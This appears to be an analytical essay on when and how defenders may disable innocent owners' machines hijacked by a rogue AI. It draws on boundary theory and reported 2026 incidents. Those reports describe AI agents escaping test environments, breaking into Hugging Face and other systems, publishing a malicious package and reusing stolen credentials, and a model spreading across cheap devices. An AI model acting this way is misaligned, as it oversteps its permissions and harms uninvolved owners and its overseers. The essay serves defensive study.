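# Disabling hijacked machines owned by innocent third parties

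## Hijacked machines, their owners and the question of boundaries

A rogue AI, one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, needs computers to run on, and some of them may belong to people who have nothing to do with it. An intruder, human or artificial, can use a company's server, a rented cloud account or a household's router without permission, and the owner may never notice. Anyone trying to stop the AI can harm this innocent owner by blocking the hijacked machine's traffic, deleting files on it, switching it off or erasing its storage. The subject draws on computer security, the law and ethics of damaging other people's property in an emergency, and AI safety research about "boundaries" and when others may cross them.

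Suppose an eight-person dental supply firm keeps its orders, invoices and customer records on a server it rents from a hosting company. The last backup is nine days old. One Saturday night, a security engineer at another company traces an attack on a hospital's network to a rogue AI and finds that part of the AI runs on the firm's server. Nobody at the firm answers the phone. The engineer can get into the server, but the AI has scattered copies of itself among the firm's files and restarts within minutes of every attempt to stop it. The engineer concludes that only wiping the server, including the firm's records, will end the attack. In a real case that conclusion would be the first thing to doubt, but assume here that it is correct.

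### The parties

Seven parties are involved. The first two are the AI and the developer who trained it and has lost control of it. The dental firm is the owner. The hosting company, or host, runs the hardware under a contract with the firm. Other customers may share that hardware, since hosts commonly divide one physical computer among several customers, and a clumsy shutdown would take their websites down too. The hospital's patients are the people at risk. The last party is the person who acts, here an engineer who has no tie to the owner and, unlike the host, cannot cut the power. The decision would look different if the host or the police made it.

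It is easy to overlook the customers who rely on a hijacked machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an AI agent, under loose human direction, that attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure, including a healthcare organisation. It is unclear whether the agent got into all 13, so shutting down the provider's servers to stop it could have cut off organisations it had never reached.

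### What a machine can do for a rogue AI

A hijacked machine can run the AI's model, store copies of the model, relay the AI's traffic or supply credentials, and these uses have very different hardware requirements.

Running the model takes the most memory and computation. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. The hardware has to hold them in memory and compute with many of them for each piece of text it produces. A model with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 13 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. A home router has far less memory than that. A rack of AI chips in a data centre has many times more, and can run many copies of far larger models at once.

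An intruder can partly make up for weak machines by pooling them. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 apiece, with each box holding a portion of the model. The researchers did not build anything that could infect televisions in people's homes. They found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could manage many of the individual steps of spreading to a new machine but made mistakes when combining them. One model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle between test machines in a simplified set-up, and Anthropic expects that small models could do the same by the end of 2026 if the trend holds. If each box in a pool holds a different portion of the model, disabling any one of them may stall the whole model, unless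 the AI keeps spares.

Many people run language models on their own servers, and an intruder who finds one open can also use the model already there. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), the security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 servers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, and were open to anyone on the internet. Nearly half could carry out actions as well as write text. Ollama doesn't require a password unless someone sets one up, so the owners of these servers are innocent to different degrees. A company that ignored repeated warnings is less innocent than a hobbyist who kept the default settings, who is careless at worst.

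Relaying traffic takes almost no computing power, so a router can do it. The AI's messages pass through the household's connection, and the attack appears to the victim to come from that address. Storing copies takes disk space, which an ordinary server or cloud account has plenty of. A machine may also be worth breaking into just for the credentials (passwords and access keys) on it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) relays Amazon's finding about a campaign that its decoy systems recorded in October and early November 2026. People ran the campaign and used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. In such a case, cancelling the key is more effective than wiping the machine that leaked it, and it leaves the owner's data intact.

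The owners differ as much as the hardware. A rack of AI chips usually belongs to a company with technical staff, logs and a hosting contract, so someone can be reached to check the machines. A router usually belongs to a household that may not know it has a password. Wiping the router destroys little beyond its settings, but it cuts the household off until someone sets it up again, and an AI that relays traffic through routers will probably use thousands of them. A server like the dental firm's falls between these cases, because it holds years of work but its owner has no one on duty at night.

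### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for the site. They left a small program there that kept collecting new orders and sending back results.

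The agents also used resources belonging to two owners who had no part in the tests. From July 9 to July 13 they stored credentials and attack files in one person's account on another platform, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They also took over a container, a walled-off share of a computer, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and sent traffic out through it. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. Hugging Face owned the 41 workers and also hosted the users whose exposed credentials the agents had picked up.

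The agents used these machines as a foothold, for storage and as a relay, while the models ran inside OpenAI's research environment. Wiping all 41 workers would have removed the agents' foothold at Hugging Face but would not have stopped the agents. OpenAI had the simplest remedy because it could stop them at the source. It did so, but it did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after the last day of the attack.

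Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found in a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, in which a model got into the real systems of outside organisations after a misconfiguration left supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet. In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into its systems. The registry's automatic defences took the package down, which stopped new infections without anyone touching the 15 systems but did not help those already infected.

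Anthropic's account also bears on how much an owner can be expected to know. The two affected organisations it had reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published, and the dental firm's unanswered phone is a realistic example of that difficulty.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec made public on October 21, 2026. Symantec had put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected language model, and the agent's operators sent it their entire set of instructions. These told whatever model received them to look for further targets, steal data and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The agent could also look for more exposed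 models, whose owners would pay for the computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the decoy did not carry out any of the tools' actions, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave no number of victims. The capture is therefore good evidence of what someone built, but not of how many machines it took over. People ran the agent for money, so it was not rogue in the strict sense, despite TechRadar's headline. Still, with a limit of 100,000 steps, it could keep working unsupervised for a long time if its operator lost interest.

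Experts dispute how well the word "rogue" fits even the July incident. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do in a badly secured test, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the affair negligence. Both may be right about the cause, but the cause matters less to the owner of a hijacked server, who has the same intruder whether the AI has aims of its own or is trying too hard to answer a test question.

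No one has reported a case fully like the dental firm's, in which the AI itself runs on somebody else's hardware. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes full escape, which he regards as still hypothetical and perhaps close, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, both of which AI agents have done. Anthropic likewise reports that none of its models copied itself out. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told Gulf News that a fully escaped AI would be on hardware where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". The developer's off switch would then no longer help, and someone would have to act on the owner's machine.

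### Rights, infringement and necessity

Whether the engineer may wipe the server depends first on what the dental firm can demand of her. A right here means a claim on how other people behave. If a woman owns a bicycle, others owe it to her to leave it alone, even on days when they have a use for it and she doesn't. The firm has the same kind of claim over its records, and over the server for as long as it pays the rent.

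To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to do so without justification. Suppose a passer-by smashes a car window to rescue a small child from the heat, and a thief smashes another car's window to steal a handbag. Both owners had a right that nobody break their windows, so both the passer-by and the thief infringed a right, but only the thief violated one. Some philosophers hold instead that the first owner's right never covered a window with an overheating child behind it. On either view the passer-by acted well, but the views differ on what she owes afterwards. If she infringed a right, she may still owe the owner an explanation at least, and possibly a new window, whereas if the owner had no such right, it is hard to see why she would owe anything. The dental firm lost nine days of orders, and whether it is owed anything may depend on which view is correct.

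The passer-by's justification is necessity, which permits someone to harm another's interests when nothing less would prevent a much greater harm. Suppose a pipe bursts in a flat whose owner is abroad and did nothing wrong, and water runs through the ceiling below into a fuse box. A neighbour breaks down the owner's door and turns off the water. Necessity would not justify this if the caretaker downstairs had a key, because the neighbour could have got in without breaking the door, or if the water was only staining the wallpaper, because the harm prevented would not be much greater than the harm done.

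Like the neighbour, the engineer faces a danger that comes from an innocent person's property, but the engineer's position is worse in two respects. The engineer has to infer the AI's presence from logs and traffic and may have the wrong machine, whereas the neighbour can see the water. Wiping the server also destroys what the firm most needs from it, while closing a tap destroys nothing in the flat.

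Proposals in AI safety approach the same problem using the idea of a boundary, which separates an agent from its surroundings and which others must not cross without consent. "Crossing" is a neutral term that applies to the neighbour who forced the door as well as to a burglar. If the rented server lies inside the firm's boundary, the engineer who wipes it crosses that boundary and infringes the firm's right. She also violates that right unless necessity or something else justifies her action.

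As of mid-November 2026, there is no known public operation in which anyone disabled an innocent third party's machine to stop a rogue AI. OpenAI came closest in July, when it had the agents' publicly accessible files preserved and then removed from Organization 1's platform. That involved an outsider's account but, as OpenAI describes it, disabled no one's machine. The practical evidence therefore comes from operations against ordinary malware. dpa-AFX's *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026) reports one such operation, in which US authorities removed a program from more than 100 servers with a court's authorisation. This evidence applies only partly to rogue AI, because most malware follows a fixed program, and those who remove it can study a copy beforehand and know fairly well what it will do. An AI agent may adapt, as in the attack on the European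 telecom, where the agent wrote itself a new tool when the defences blocked one.

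## Whether the machine lies inside its owner's boundary

The engineer needs a justification for wiping the dental firm's server only if doing so crosses a boundary of the firm's. Whether it does depends on what a boundary is, whether a rented server can lie inside one, and whether the AI's break-in or the firm's likely wishes mean that she crosses none.

### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) describes a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively. He uses "living system" broadly. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, the distance between two social groups that keep apart, and a national border. The fence and the firewall matter most here because both protect people by protecting things they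 own or use. Critch adds that an outsider should be able to find the boundary without taking the system's word for where it is, and that not just any constraint or social norm counts.

Critch's interest came partly from bargaining theory. A party's bargaining power depends on what it has left if the talks fail, and this fallback is worth little if the other side can interfere with it. For many people the fallback is their home. The dental firm's records play a similar role, because the firm isn't really free to refuse a bad offer if a stranger may erase its orders and invoices whenever it refuses.

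The mathematics comes in a later essay. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the inside, V (for "viscera")
- the active boundary, A, which the inside mostly controls and through which the system acts
- the passive boundary, P, which the surroundings mostly control and through which the system perceives
- the environment, E, which is everything else

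In the ideal case, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Statisticians use the term "Markov blanket" for a layer that screens off one set of variables from another in this way. Critch's version also divides the layer into an incoming channel, P, and an outgoing channel, A.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines a measure for each direction:

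Infiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

"Mut" stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone knows everything about the inside and the boundary now and wants to predict the inside and its actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much the prediction improves if they also learn the state of the environment. If it doesn't improve, no information got in except through P. Exfiltration is the same measure for information that gets out without passing through A. "Agg" combines the values from each moment into one figure, such as their average or maximum.

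*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023), a plain-language account of Critch's essay, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. Lakin admits that every real blanket leaks, since viruses in the air get into people all the time, but points out that people work to keep the leaks small.

Critch also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep the arrangement going. He describes how they do this with a decision rule, which takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for V and A a moment later. In his example, two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. If Alex opens up and lets Bailey's own decision rule determine whether Bailey opens too, there is a crossing but no violation. Critch uses "violation" for any crossing that overrides the other side's decision rule, whether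 or not it is justified. In the vocabulary of rights, such a crossing is only an infringement.

### From a laptop to a rented server

Suppose a translator works alone on his own laptop. The laptop does nothing to keep itself going, so it isn't a living system, and the boundary has to go around the man and the laptop together. The inside consists of his thoughts and the laptop's files and programs. The active boundary includes his voice, his hands and the messages the laptop sends. The passive boundary includes his eyes, his ears and the laptop's network connection and USB socket.

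Some philosophy supports drawing the line so wide. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes objects around the person. A laptop full of the translator's glossaries and half-finished drafts is a plausible candidate. But this argument depends on use, not ownership. A spare laptop in his cupboard would fall outside the boundary even though he owns it just as much, while one he borrowed from a client and uses every day might fall inside.

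Now suppose that three things happen to the laptop:

1. An email arrives. It reaches the network connection, and then he reads it. Once you know what reached the connection, knowing about the sender doesn't help you predict what happens inside, so infiltration is zero.
2. Someone opens the case and swaps the disk for a blank one. The files vanish although nothing came through the passive boundary, and you could have predicted it only by knowing about the person with the screwdriver. Infiltration is above zero.
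3. Someone exploits a software flaw and wipes the disk over the internet. The command reached the network connection just as the email did. Once you know that it arrived, the environment tells you nothing more, so infiltration is zero again.

The last result is wrong, because the translator has lost the same thing as when someone took his disk. The formula would also fail to count the AI's break-in to the dental firm's server as a boundary violation if the AI came in over the network. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly complains that it doesn't help much to know an attacker can hijack you only through your normal inputs.

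The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a better test in a reply to Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He defines a boundary as a division within a simplified causal model of the world, and physical space doesn't determine where it runs. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the model's predictions worse, compared with the best model that has the same parts but lets influences pass freely between them. In a simple model of the translator, his files change only when he or someone he has let in changes them. An email fits that model, but a wipe by a stranger doesn't, however the command arrived.

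Neither test measures harm. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that someone will swap the translator's disk in the next minute, and that otherwise his files will stay as they are. Learning from the environment whether the swap is coming then provides about 0.011 bits on average, whether the disk holds a shopping list or ten years of work. Someone who opened the case and added a megabyte of random numbers could cause up to eight million bits of infiltration without doing any damage. The number of bits can help establish that something crossed the boundary, but judging the harm requires looking at what the owner lost.

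The dental firm is harder to map. Its inside includes eight people, their plans and the records on the rented server. It acts through its invoices and website, and it perceives through its order form, login page and phone, though nobody answers the phone on a Saturday night. The host complicates the mapping because its technicians belong to the environment but can move the firm's account to another computer or cut the power without using the login page. The firm's staff also reach their own records over the public internet, so parts of the firm's inside communicate with each other through the environment.

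Critch's definition allows for this, since he says the parts needn't be distinct regions of space and the separation need only be approximate. Encryption also helps, because an outsider can delay the staff's traffic but can hardly read or alter it. Still, a metal case forms part of the translator's boundary, while the firm's depends largely on passwords and a contract.

It also isn't obvious which part of the boundary the login page belongs to, since the host may run the software while the firm chooses who gets a password. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier formalism Critch compares with his own, objects that both sides, or neither, will seem to control some parts of a boundary. Critch replies that one could use the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result among its contributors, to work out how far each side controls each feature. He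 concedes that someone must first decide how to divide the boundary into features.

### Whether property belongs inside

By Critch's definition, a rogue AI might have a boundary too. It takes in messages, acts on them and restarts whenever someone stops it, which looks much like a system that makes decisions to keep itself going. If so, the engineer crosses the AI's boundary by deleting it. Few people would call that a reason to leave the AI alone, so the definition alone can't settle whose boundaries deserve respect.

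Davidad wanted to use boundaries in an AI safety plan. In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that he means first of all the boundaries around humans, then to some degree those of plants and animals, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. He aims to state precisely the prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding them from cooperation. The dental firm is at most an institution, so its boundary may not count, but those of the eight people in it certainly do. On this view, the server matters because of what its loss does to them.

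His reply to *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that such a loss may lie outside a person's boundary. Asked about someone who destroys all your food sources without touching your body, he answers that this almost surely doesn't pierce your boundary. He concludes that an AI safety plan must secure things like food and clean water separately. If a person's food lies outside the boundary, a firm's invoices presumably do too.

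Lakin took a different view of the same case, writing that it could count as crossing a boundary if boundaries include property rights. Someone replied that the food sources belong to a farmer, not to the person who eats the food. If so, whoever destroys them crosses the farmer's boundary. This reply is more helpful for hijacked machines because it distinguishes the owner from people who merely rely on the owner. If the firm's server goes down, dentists waiting for gloves and fillings lose something, but the engineer crosses the firm's boundary, not theirs, and their loss counts as a side effect.

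Property is a less definite boundary than skin. In a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue, miyazono points out that boundaries could formalise property rights, but that property lines vary a great deal because culture, local law and custom determine them. Someone with good enough instruments could find where the translator's body ends, but would need to know about the contract to find where the dental firm's share of a server ends. Miyazono also sees an advantage in this dependence on law, since a safety system could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects.

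Boundaries that depend on custom can still be stable and easy to see. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* quotes the economist David Friedman, who describes property as a network of Schelling points, which are solutions people choose because each expects the others to choose them too. In Friedman's example, a man puts up with his neighbour's ugly flowers but retaliates if the neighbour dumps garbage on his lawn. Both men know where the lawn begins, although physics doesn't determine it. Similarly, the host and the firm know whose account is whose, and an intruder who steals a password knows that it belongs to somebody else.

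If custom can create boundaries, people may claim too many of them. Another commenter on Part 1 asked how the theory would recognise a spurious boundary, and gave most software patents as an example. A firm might claim that nobody may filter the traffic its server sends out, but that boundary would be spurious because it reaches into other people's networks. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raises the deeper worry that if my boundary takes in everything about me, other people cross it constantly, and the theory has to rely on implied consent to excuse them. Counting property as part of the boundary invites this problem, since every email changes a few bytes on somebody's disk.

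Even so, the case for counting property seems stronger. If property didn't count, a thief who empties the dental firm's server would cross no boundary, and hardly anyone believes that. Critch's example of a yard fence would also be strange if only bodies counted. But law and custom set the boundary around a server, and it matters mostly because people depend on what is inside. Resetting a router is therefore a much less serious crossing than destroying a firm's records.

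### Several claims on one machine

Several parties have a stake in a rented server, so it does not lie inside a single owner's boundary. The host owns the hardware, and the firm rents an account on it. The firm owns the records in that account, and the customers named in them have an interest in who reads them. Other tenants of the same computer have a claim to keep their own websites running.

Programmers use permissions to keep such claims apart. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) connects boundaries with computer security researcher Mark Miller's work on a design in which only the programs that ought to read or change a resource have permission to do so. Lakin compares a person's unique ability to observe certain things to read permission, and their unique ability to control certain things to write permission. The dental firm may read and change its own records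 but may not access the neighbouring account. Being able to shut off the whole computer doesn't entitle the host to read the firm's invoices.

One act can cross some of these boundaries without crossing others. When OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's container in July 2026, they crossed the customer's boundary but not Modal's. If the dental firm's host switches off the computer, it touches only its own hardware, but it also shuts down the firm's account and the neighbours' websites. Whether the host crosses anyone else's boundary by doing so depends on what its contracts allow, even though it owns the hardware.

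### Arguments that disabling crosses nothing

The engineer could argue that the AI has already broken the firm's boundary, so there is nothing left for her to cross. Davidad's test gives this argument a little support. In his reply to Lakin's post, he says that enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary, because a model of ordinary people assumes they can walk out the door. Pouring more concrete around someone whom others have already imprisoned adds nothing. Similarly, if the AI had scrambled the firm's records beyond recovery and permanently locked out the staff, switching off the server would add little to the firm's loss.

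The test, however, compares her act with what would have happened without it. The firm's records are intact on Saturday night, and if she leaves them alone, the staff may well have them back on Monday. Her wipe destroys records that the AI had left intact. Critch's formula can leave the total unchanged by her entry, but that is no reason to think the firm's claim has lapsed. It happens when "Agg" takes the maximum over time and her crossing is no larger than the first, whereas an average would count both.

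One contributor to the discussion of *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* describes membranes as filters and observes that a damaged agent's membrane can let in harmful things. This explains why a hijacked server is often easy to enter a second time, but it doesn't give anyone permission to enter. Passers-by who take stock from a shop after a burglar has broken its door are still thieves. The same discussion raises the possibility that repeated violations could add up to the complete loss of a boundary. Even a router that intruders have controlled for years doesn't seem to be such a case, because the household still goes online through it every evening and would notice if someone wiped it.

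A more persuasive argument, at least for a clean deletion, is that removing an intruder restores the boundary. If the engineer could remove the AI and leave everything else as it was, the firm's files would again change only when the firm changed them. But she would have to cross the boundary uninvited to do it. Lakin's compilation quotes an account of davidad's plan which says that a system that respects boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably couldn't make sure that they don't die of cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. The AI resembles an infection more than a cancer, since it came from outside, but it is now inside the boundary too.

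The AI has scattered its copies among the firm's files, so to delete them one by one she would also have to search through invoices and customer records. Whatever she learned there would leave the firm without its agreement, which is exfiltration in Critch's terms. An owner might mind this more than the entry itself, especially if the records contain medical details.

Wiping the server doesn't restore the firm's boundary in any useful sense, because the firm regains control of an empty machine. The engineer may answer that her crossing is smaller than the ones it ends at the firm and the hospital. Lakin considers a similar rule, to minimise the net number of boundary violations, in a comment exchange under his compilation, when someone raises the killing of Hitler in 1940. He dislikes how close it comes to utilitarianism. By weighing her crossing against others, the engineer admits that she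 crosses the firm's boundary and offers a justification for doing so.

The last argument is that the firm would consent. Actual consent does make a difference. In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a tumour. A protector of boundaries that made no allowance for consent would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it. If the dental firm's director answers the phone and tells the engineer to wipe the server, the engineer crosses the firm's boundary with permission and infringes none of its rights.

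Consent has limits. The patient who agreed to have a tumour removed didn't agree to lose a kidney, and a firm that asks for help with an intruder hasn't agreed to lose nine days of orders. The director can't consent on behalf of the other tenants. Pressure can also make consent worthless, for the reason Critch took from bargaining theory. If the engineer threatens to wipe the server unless the director lets her in, his "yes" proves very little, because he would lose the records anyway if he refused.

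Nobody answered on that Saturday night, so the engineer has at most presumed consent, a guess that the firm would have agreed if she had been able to ask. Doctors can presume consent when an unconscious patient needs an operation, because it is for the patient's own good and nearly everyone wants to live. Deleting the AI while leaving the files alone is fairly similar, since the firm gets rid of an intruder and loses nothing. Some owners would still object to a stranger reading their files, but most would probably be glad of the help.

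Wiping the server is different, because the hospital benefits and the firm bears the loss. Some owners would agree at once, others would ask for an hour to copy the order book first, and a few would refuse. Even if seven owners in ten would agree, the engineer has no way of knowing whether this one would, so she may be overriding the owner's wishes.

She might appeal to what the parties would have agreed to before knowing their positions. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch asks whether agents behind such a veil of ignorance would have agreed to respect one another's boundaries. She could ask whether they would also have agreed to exceptions. If firms and hospitals didn't know which of them they would turn out to be, they might well agree to let someone wipe a server to save patients, particularly if the firm could expect compensation. That would be a good argument for having such a rule, but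 it wouldn't show that this firm gave its permission.

Presumed consent stands in for an answer that nobody could get, so it is no longer available once the owner objects. Suppose the director calls back and refuses because Monday's payroll is on the server. The engineer may still be right to wipe the server if patients will otherwise die, but she then has to rely on necessity. This is true even if the director's reasons are bad. An owner who knows that his server is attacking a hospital and won't let anyone stop it may have a weaker claim from then on, and may stop being innocent, but he hasn't consented.

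### Which acts cross whose boundary

Blocking traffic outside the machine comes closest to crossing no boundary. If the hospital refuses all messages from the server's address, it is only deciding what to let through its own passive boundary. A network provider that filters out only the attack also takes nothing from the firm, which never chose to send it. But cutting off all the server's traffic stops customers from placing orders and staff from reaching their own records, even though nobody enters the machine. This resembles the house in concrete, which nobody entered either, and by davidad's test it probably pierces the firm's boundary.

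The table applies these conclusions to the dental firm's server, assuming that nobody has consented and no contract permits the act. When someone owns and uses a laptop outright, that person holds the claims to both the hardware and the data, and there are usually no other tenants.

| Act | Does it cross a boundary? | Whose? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital blocks the server's traffic at its own network | No | Nobody's |
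| A provider blocks only the AI's traffic | No, provided the firm's own traffic still gets through | Nobody's |
| A provider blocks all the server's traffic | Probably, although nobody enters the machine | The firm's, and the other tenants' if the block covers them too |
| Someone enters the account to delete the AI | Yes, even if every file survives | The firm's; customers also have a privacy claim if their records are read |
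| Someone wipes the firm's share of the server | Yes, and the firm's data are lost | The firm's; also the host's and other tenants' if the wipe goes beyond that share |
| Someone destroys the hardware | Yes | The host's, the firm's and those of any other tenants |

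## Choosing the method that intrudes least

Necessity justifies harming the dental firm only if no less harmful method would stop the attack on the hospital, so the engineer has to know the alternatives. The table lists nine methods as they would apply to the firm's server, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What the firm loses | Can someone undo it? | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
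| Asking the owner to act | Some staff time | Nothing to undo | Nobody answers, or the staff can't find the AI |
| Suspension by the host | Its website and records while the suspension lasts | Yes, apart from missed business | The host doesn't respond, or the AI also runs elsewhere |
| Seizing a command server or domain | Nothing, unless it relied on that address too | Yes | The AI needs no outside orders |
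| Blocking traffic at the internet provider | Nothing if the filter is exact, otherwise its connection | Yes, within minutes | The AI finds another route |
| Sending a stop command | Usually nothing it would notice | Yes, often by restarting | The AI doesn't obey outside commands |
| Deleting the intruder's files | Some privacy, and its own files if someone makes a mistake | Only from a copy | One copy or one way in remains |
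| Changing settings | Whatever depended on the old settings | Yes, if the owner knows about the change | The AI changes them back |
| Wiping | Everything since its last backup | Only from a copy | The AI survives elsewhere or in the backup |
| Destroying the hardware | The data, and the server until the host replaces it | No | The AI survives elsewhere |

The order is rough because a method can do the owner a lot of harm without entering the machine. Suspension leaves the firm's files alone but takes the business offline. A careful deletion requires access to the files but may leave the business running. A dental supplier might accept a Sunday offline to keep strangers out of its invoices, while an online pharmacy might prefer to give them access and stay online.

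A gentler method is an alternative only if it would work in time. If patients will be in danger within an hour, the engineer doesn't need to wait for a letter to reach the firm's director. But the hospital can block the server's address in a few minutes, and then she can see whether the attack stops.

### Asking the owner and the host

A phone call hardly burdens the firm, and if the director agrees, the engineer is making a repair that the firm wants. In their essay *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser call a defence cooperative if the owner of a network knows about and consents to everything the defence does there. By their definition, passing on a warning or a list of hostile addresses is always cooperative.

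Warnings can solve much of the problem. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, to leave web shells on many servers. A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder send the server commands later. Owners removed the shells from thousands of computers themselves, according to the law firm Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI, which had published a joint warning on March 10, counted hundreds of shells still on US servers at the end of the month. The owners of those servers presumably hadn't heard the warning, understood it or managed to act on it.

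If the hijacker is a rogue AI, the engineer has to send the warning through a channel the AI doesn't control. If the dental firm's email runs through the hijacked server, the AI could read her message first, delete it, or answer it in the director's name. A "yes" or "no" from that address is therefore no evidence of what the director wants. The engineer should phone instead, using a number from somewhere other than the firm's website, which the AI may also be able to edit.

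If the firm doesn't answer, its hosting company might. Hosting contracts commonly let the host suspend an account that attacks other people, so the firm has usually agreed to this in advance. The host can also suspend the account without looking inside it. If the firm's server is virtual (a share of a larger computer that runs as if it were a separate machine), the host can usually pause it. Pausing it stops the AI and leaves the firm's records unchanged, and may also preserve the contents of the server's memory for investigators.

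Suspension can still go wrong. The night staff may deal only with power cuts, or may distrust a stranger's report, with some reason, because a dishonest competitor could send the same report to take the dental firm offline. If the host deletes suspended accounts after a fixed period, it also needs to halt that deletion, or the server will eventually be wiped anyway. But if the host can pause the server on Saturday night, the engineer is wrong to conclude that only wiping it will end the attack. Her argument holds only if the host can't be reached or refuses to help.

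### Seizing command servers and domains

Most of the practical evidence comes from botnets. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls through a command server, the computer that sends out orders. The machines usually find this server through a domain name such as example.com, which the internet's directory, the domain name system (DNS), translates into a numerical address. Police who seize the domain can point it at their own computer, so that the hijacked machines contact the police for orders and the police don't have to enter the machines.

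In March 2026, US authorities used this method against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had hijacked more than three million devices, most of them devices such as routers, webcams and video recorders. According to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), criminals used the botnets to flood targets with traffic at up to about 30 terabits per second. The authorities seized domains and virtual servers to cut the operators' communications, while Canadian and German police acted against the operators. The department describes no attempt to clean the devices. The owners therefore lost nothing, but their devices presumably remained infected, and another intruder could exploit the same weaknesses.

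Seizing command servers and domains doesn't necessarily stop the software on infected machines. Coreflood, a program that stole passwords and bank details, had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade when US authorities seized its five command servers and 29 domains in 2011. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, copies already installed would keep running and collecting information even if the servers didn't respond.

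Some botnets have no central server to seize. In Sality, which dates from 2003, the infected machines passed commands to one another. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the security company CrowdStrike carried out a "peer-to-peer sinkhole operation" in 2026, while authorities in four countries acted against related domains. In such an operation, defenders typically add their own computers to the network, so that infected machines exchange messages with them instead of with each other. This alters the owners' machines slightly, by changing the malware's list of contacts, but leaves the owners' own files unchanged.

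### Where the AI's model runs

Whether seizure would stop a rogue AI depends on where its model runs. The program that OpenAI's agents left at Hugging Face in July worked much like a bot, with the models at OpenAI as its command server. In such a case, if the developer stops the model or a cloud company closes the account that runs it, every hijacked machine used as a relay goes idle, and no one has to access it. The owners still have to remove the leftover program and change any stolen passwords, but they can do this in their own time.

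A model running on the hijacked machine can choose its next target itself, so seizing a domain won't leave it waiting for instructions as it would a simple bot. The seizure may still cut the model off from other copies or from a store of stolen data. An AI that uses other people's models, like the agent that Symantec's decoy exposed, may also switch to another model when it loses access to one.

A model split across several devices, like the one Anthropic ran on 15 television boxes, is easier to interrupt than one running on a single device. The boxes have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text, so blocking the traffic between them may stall the model while each box still works. In that case, a filter at the internet provider could stop the model without anyone having to reset equipment in many homes.

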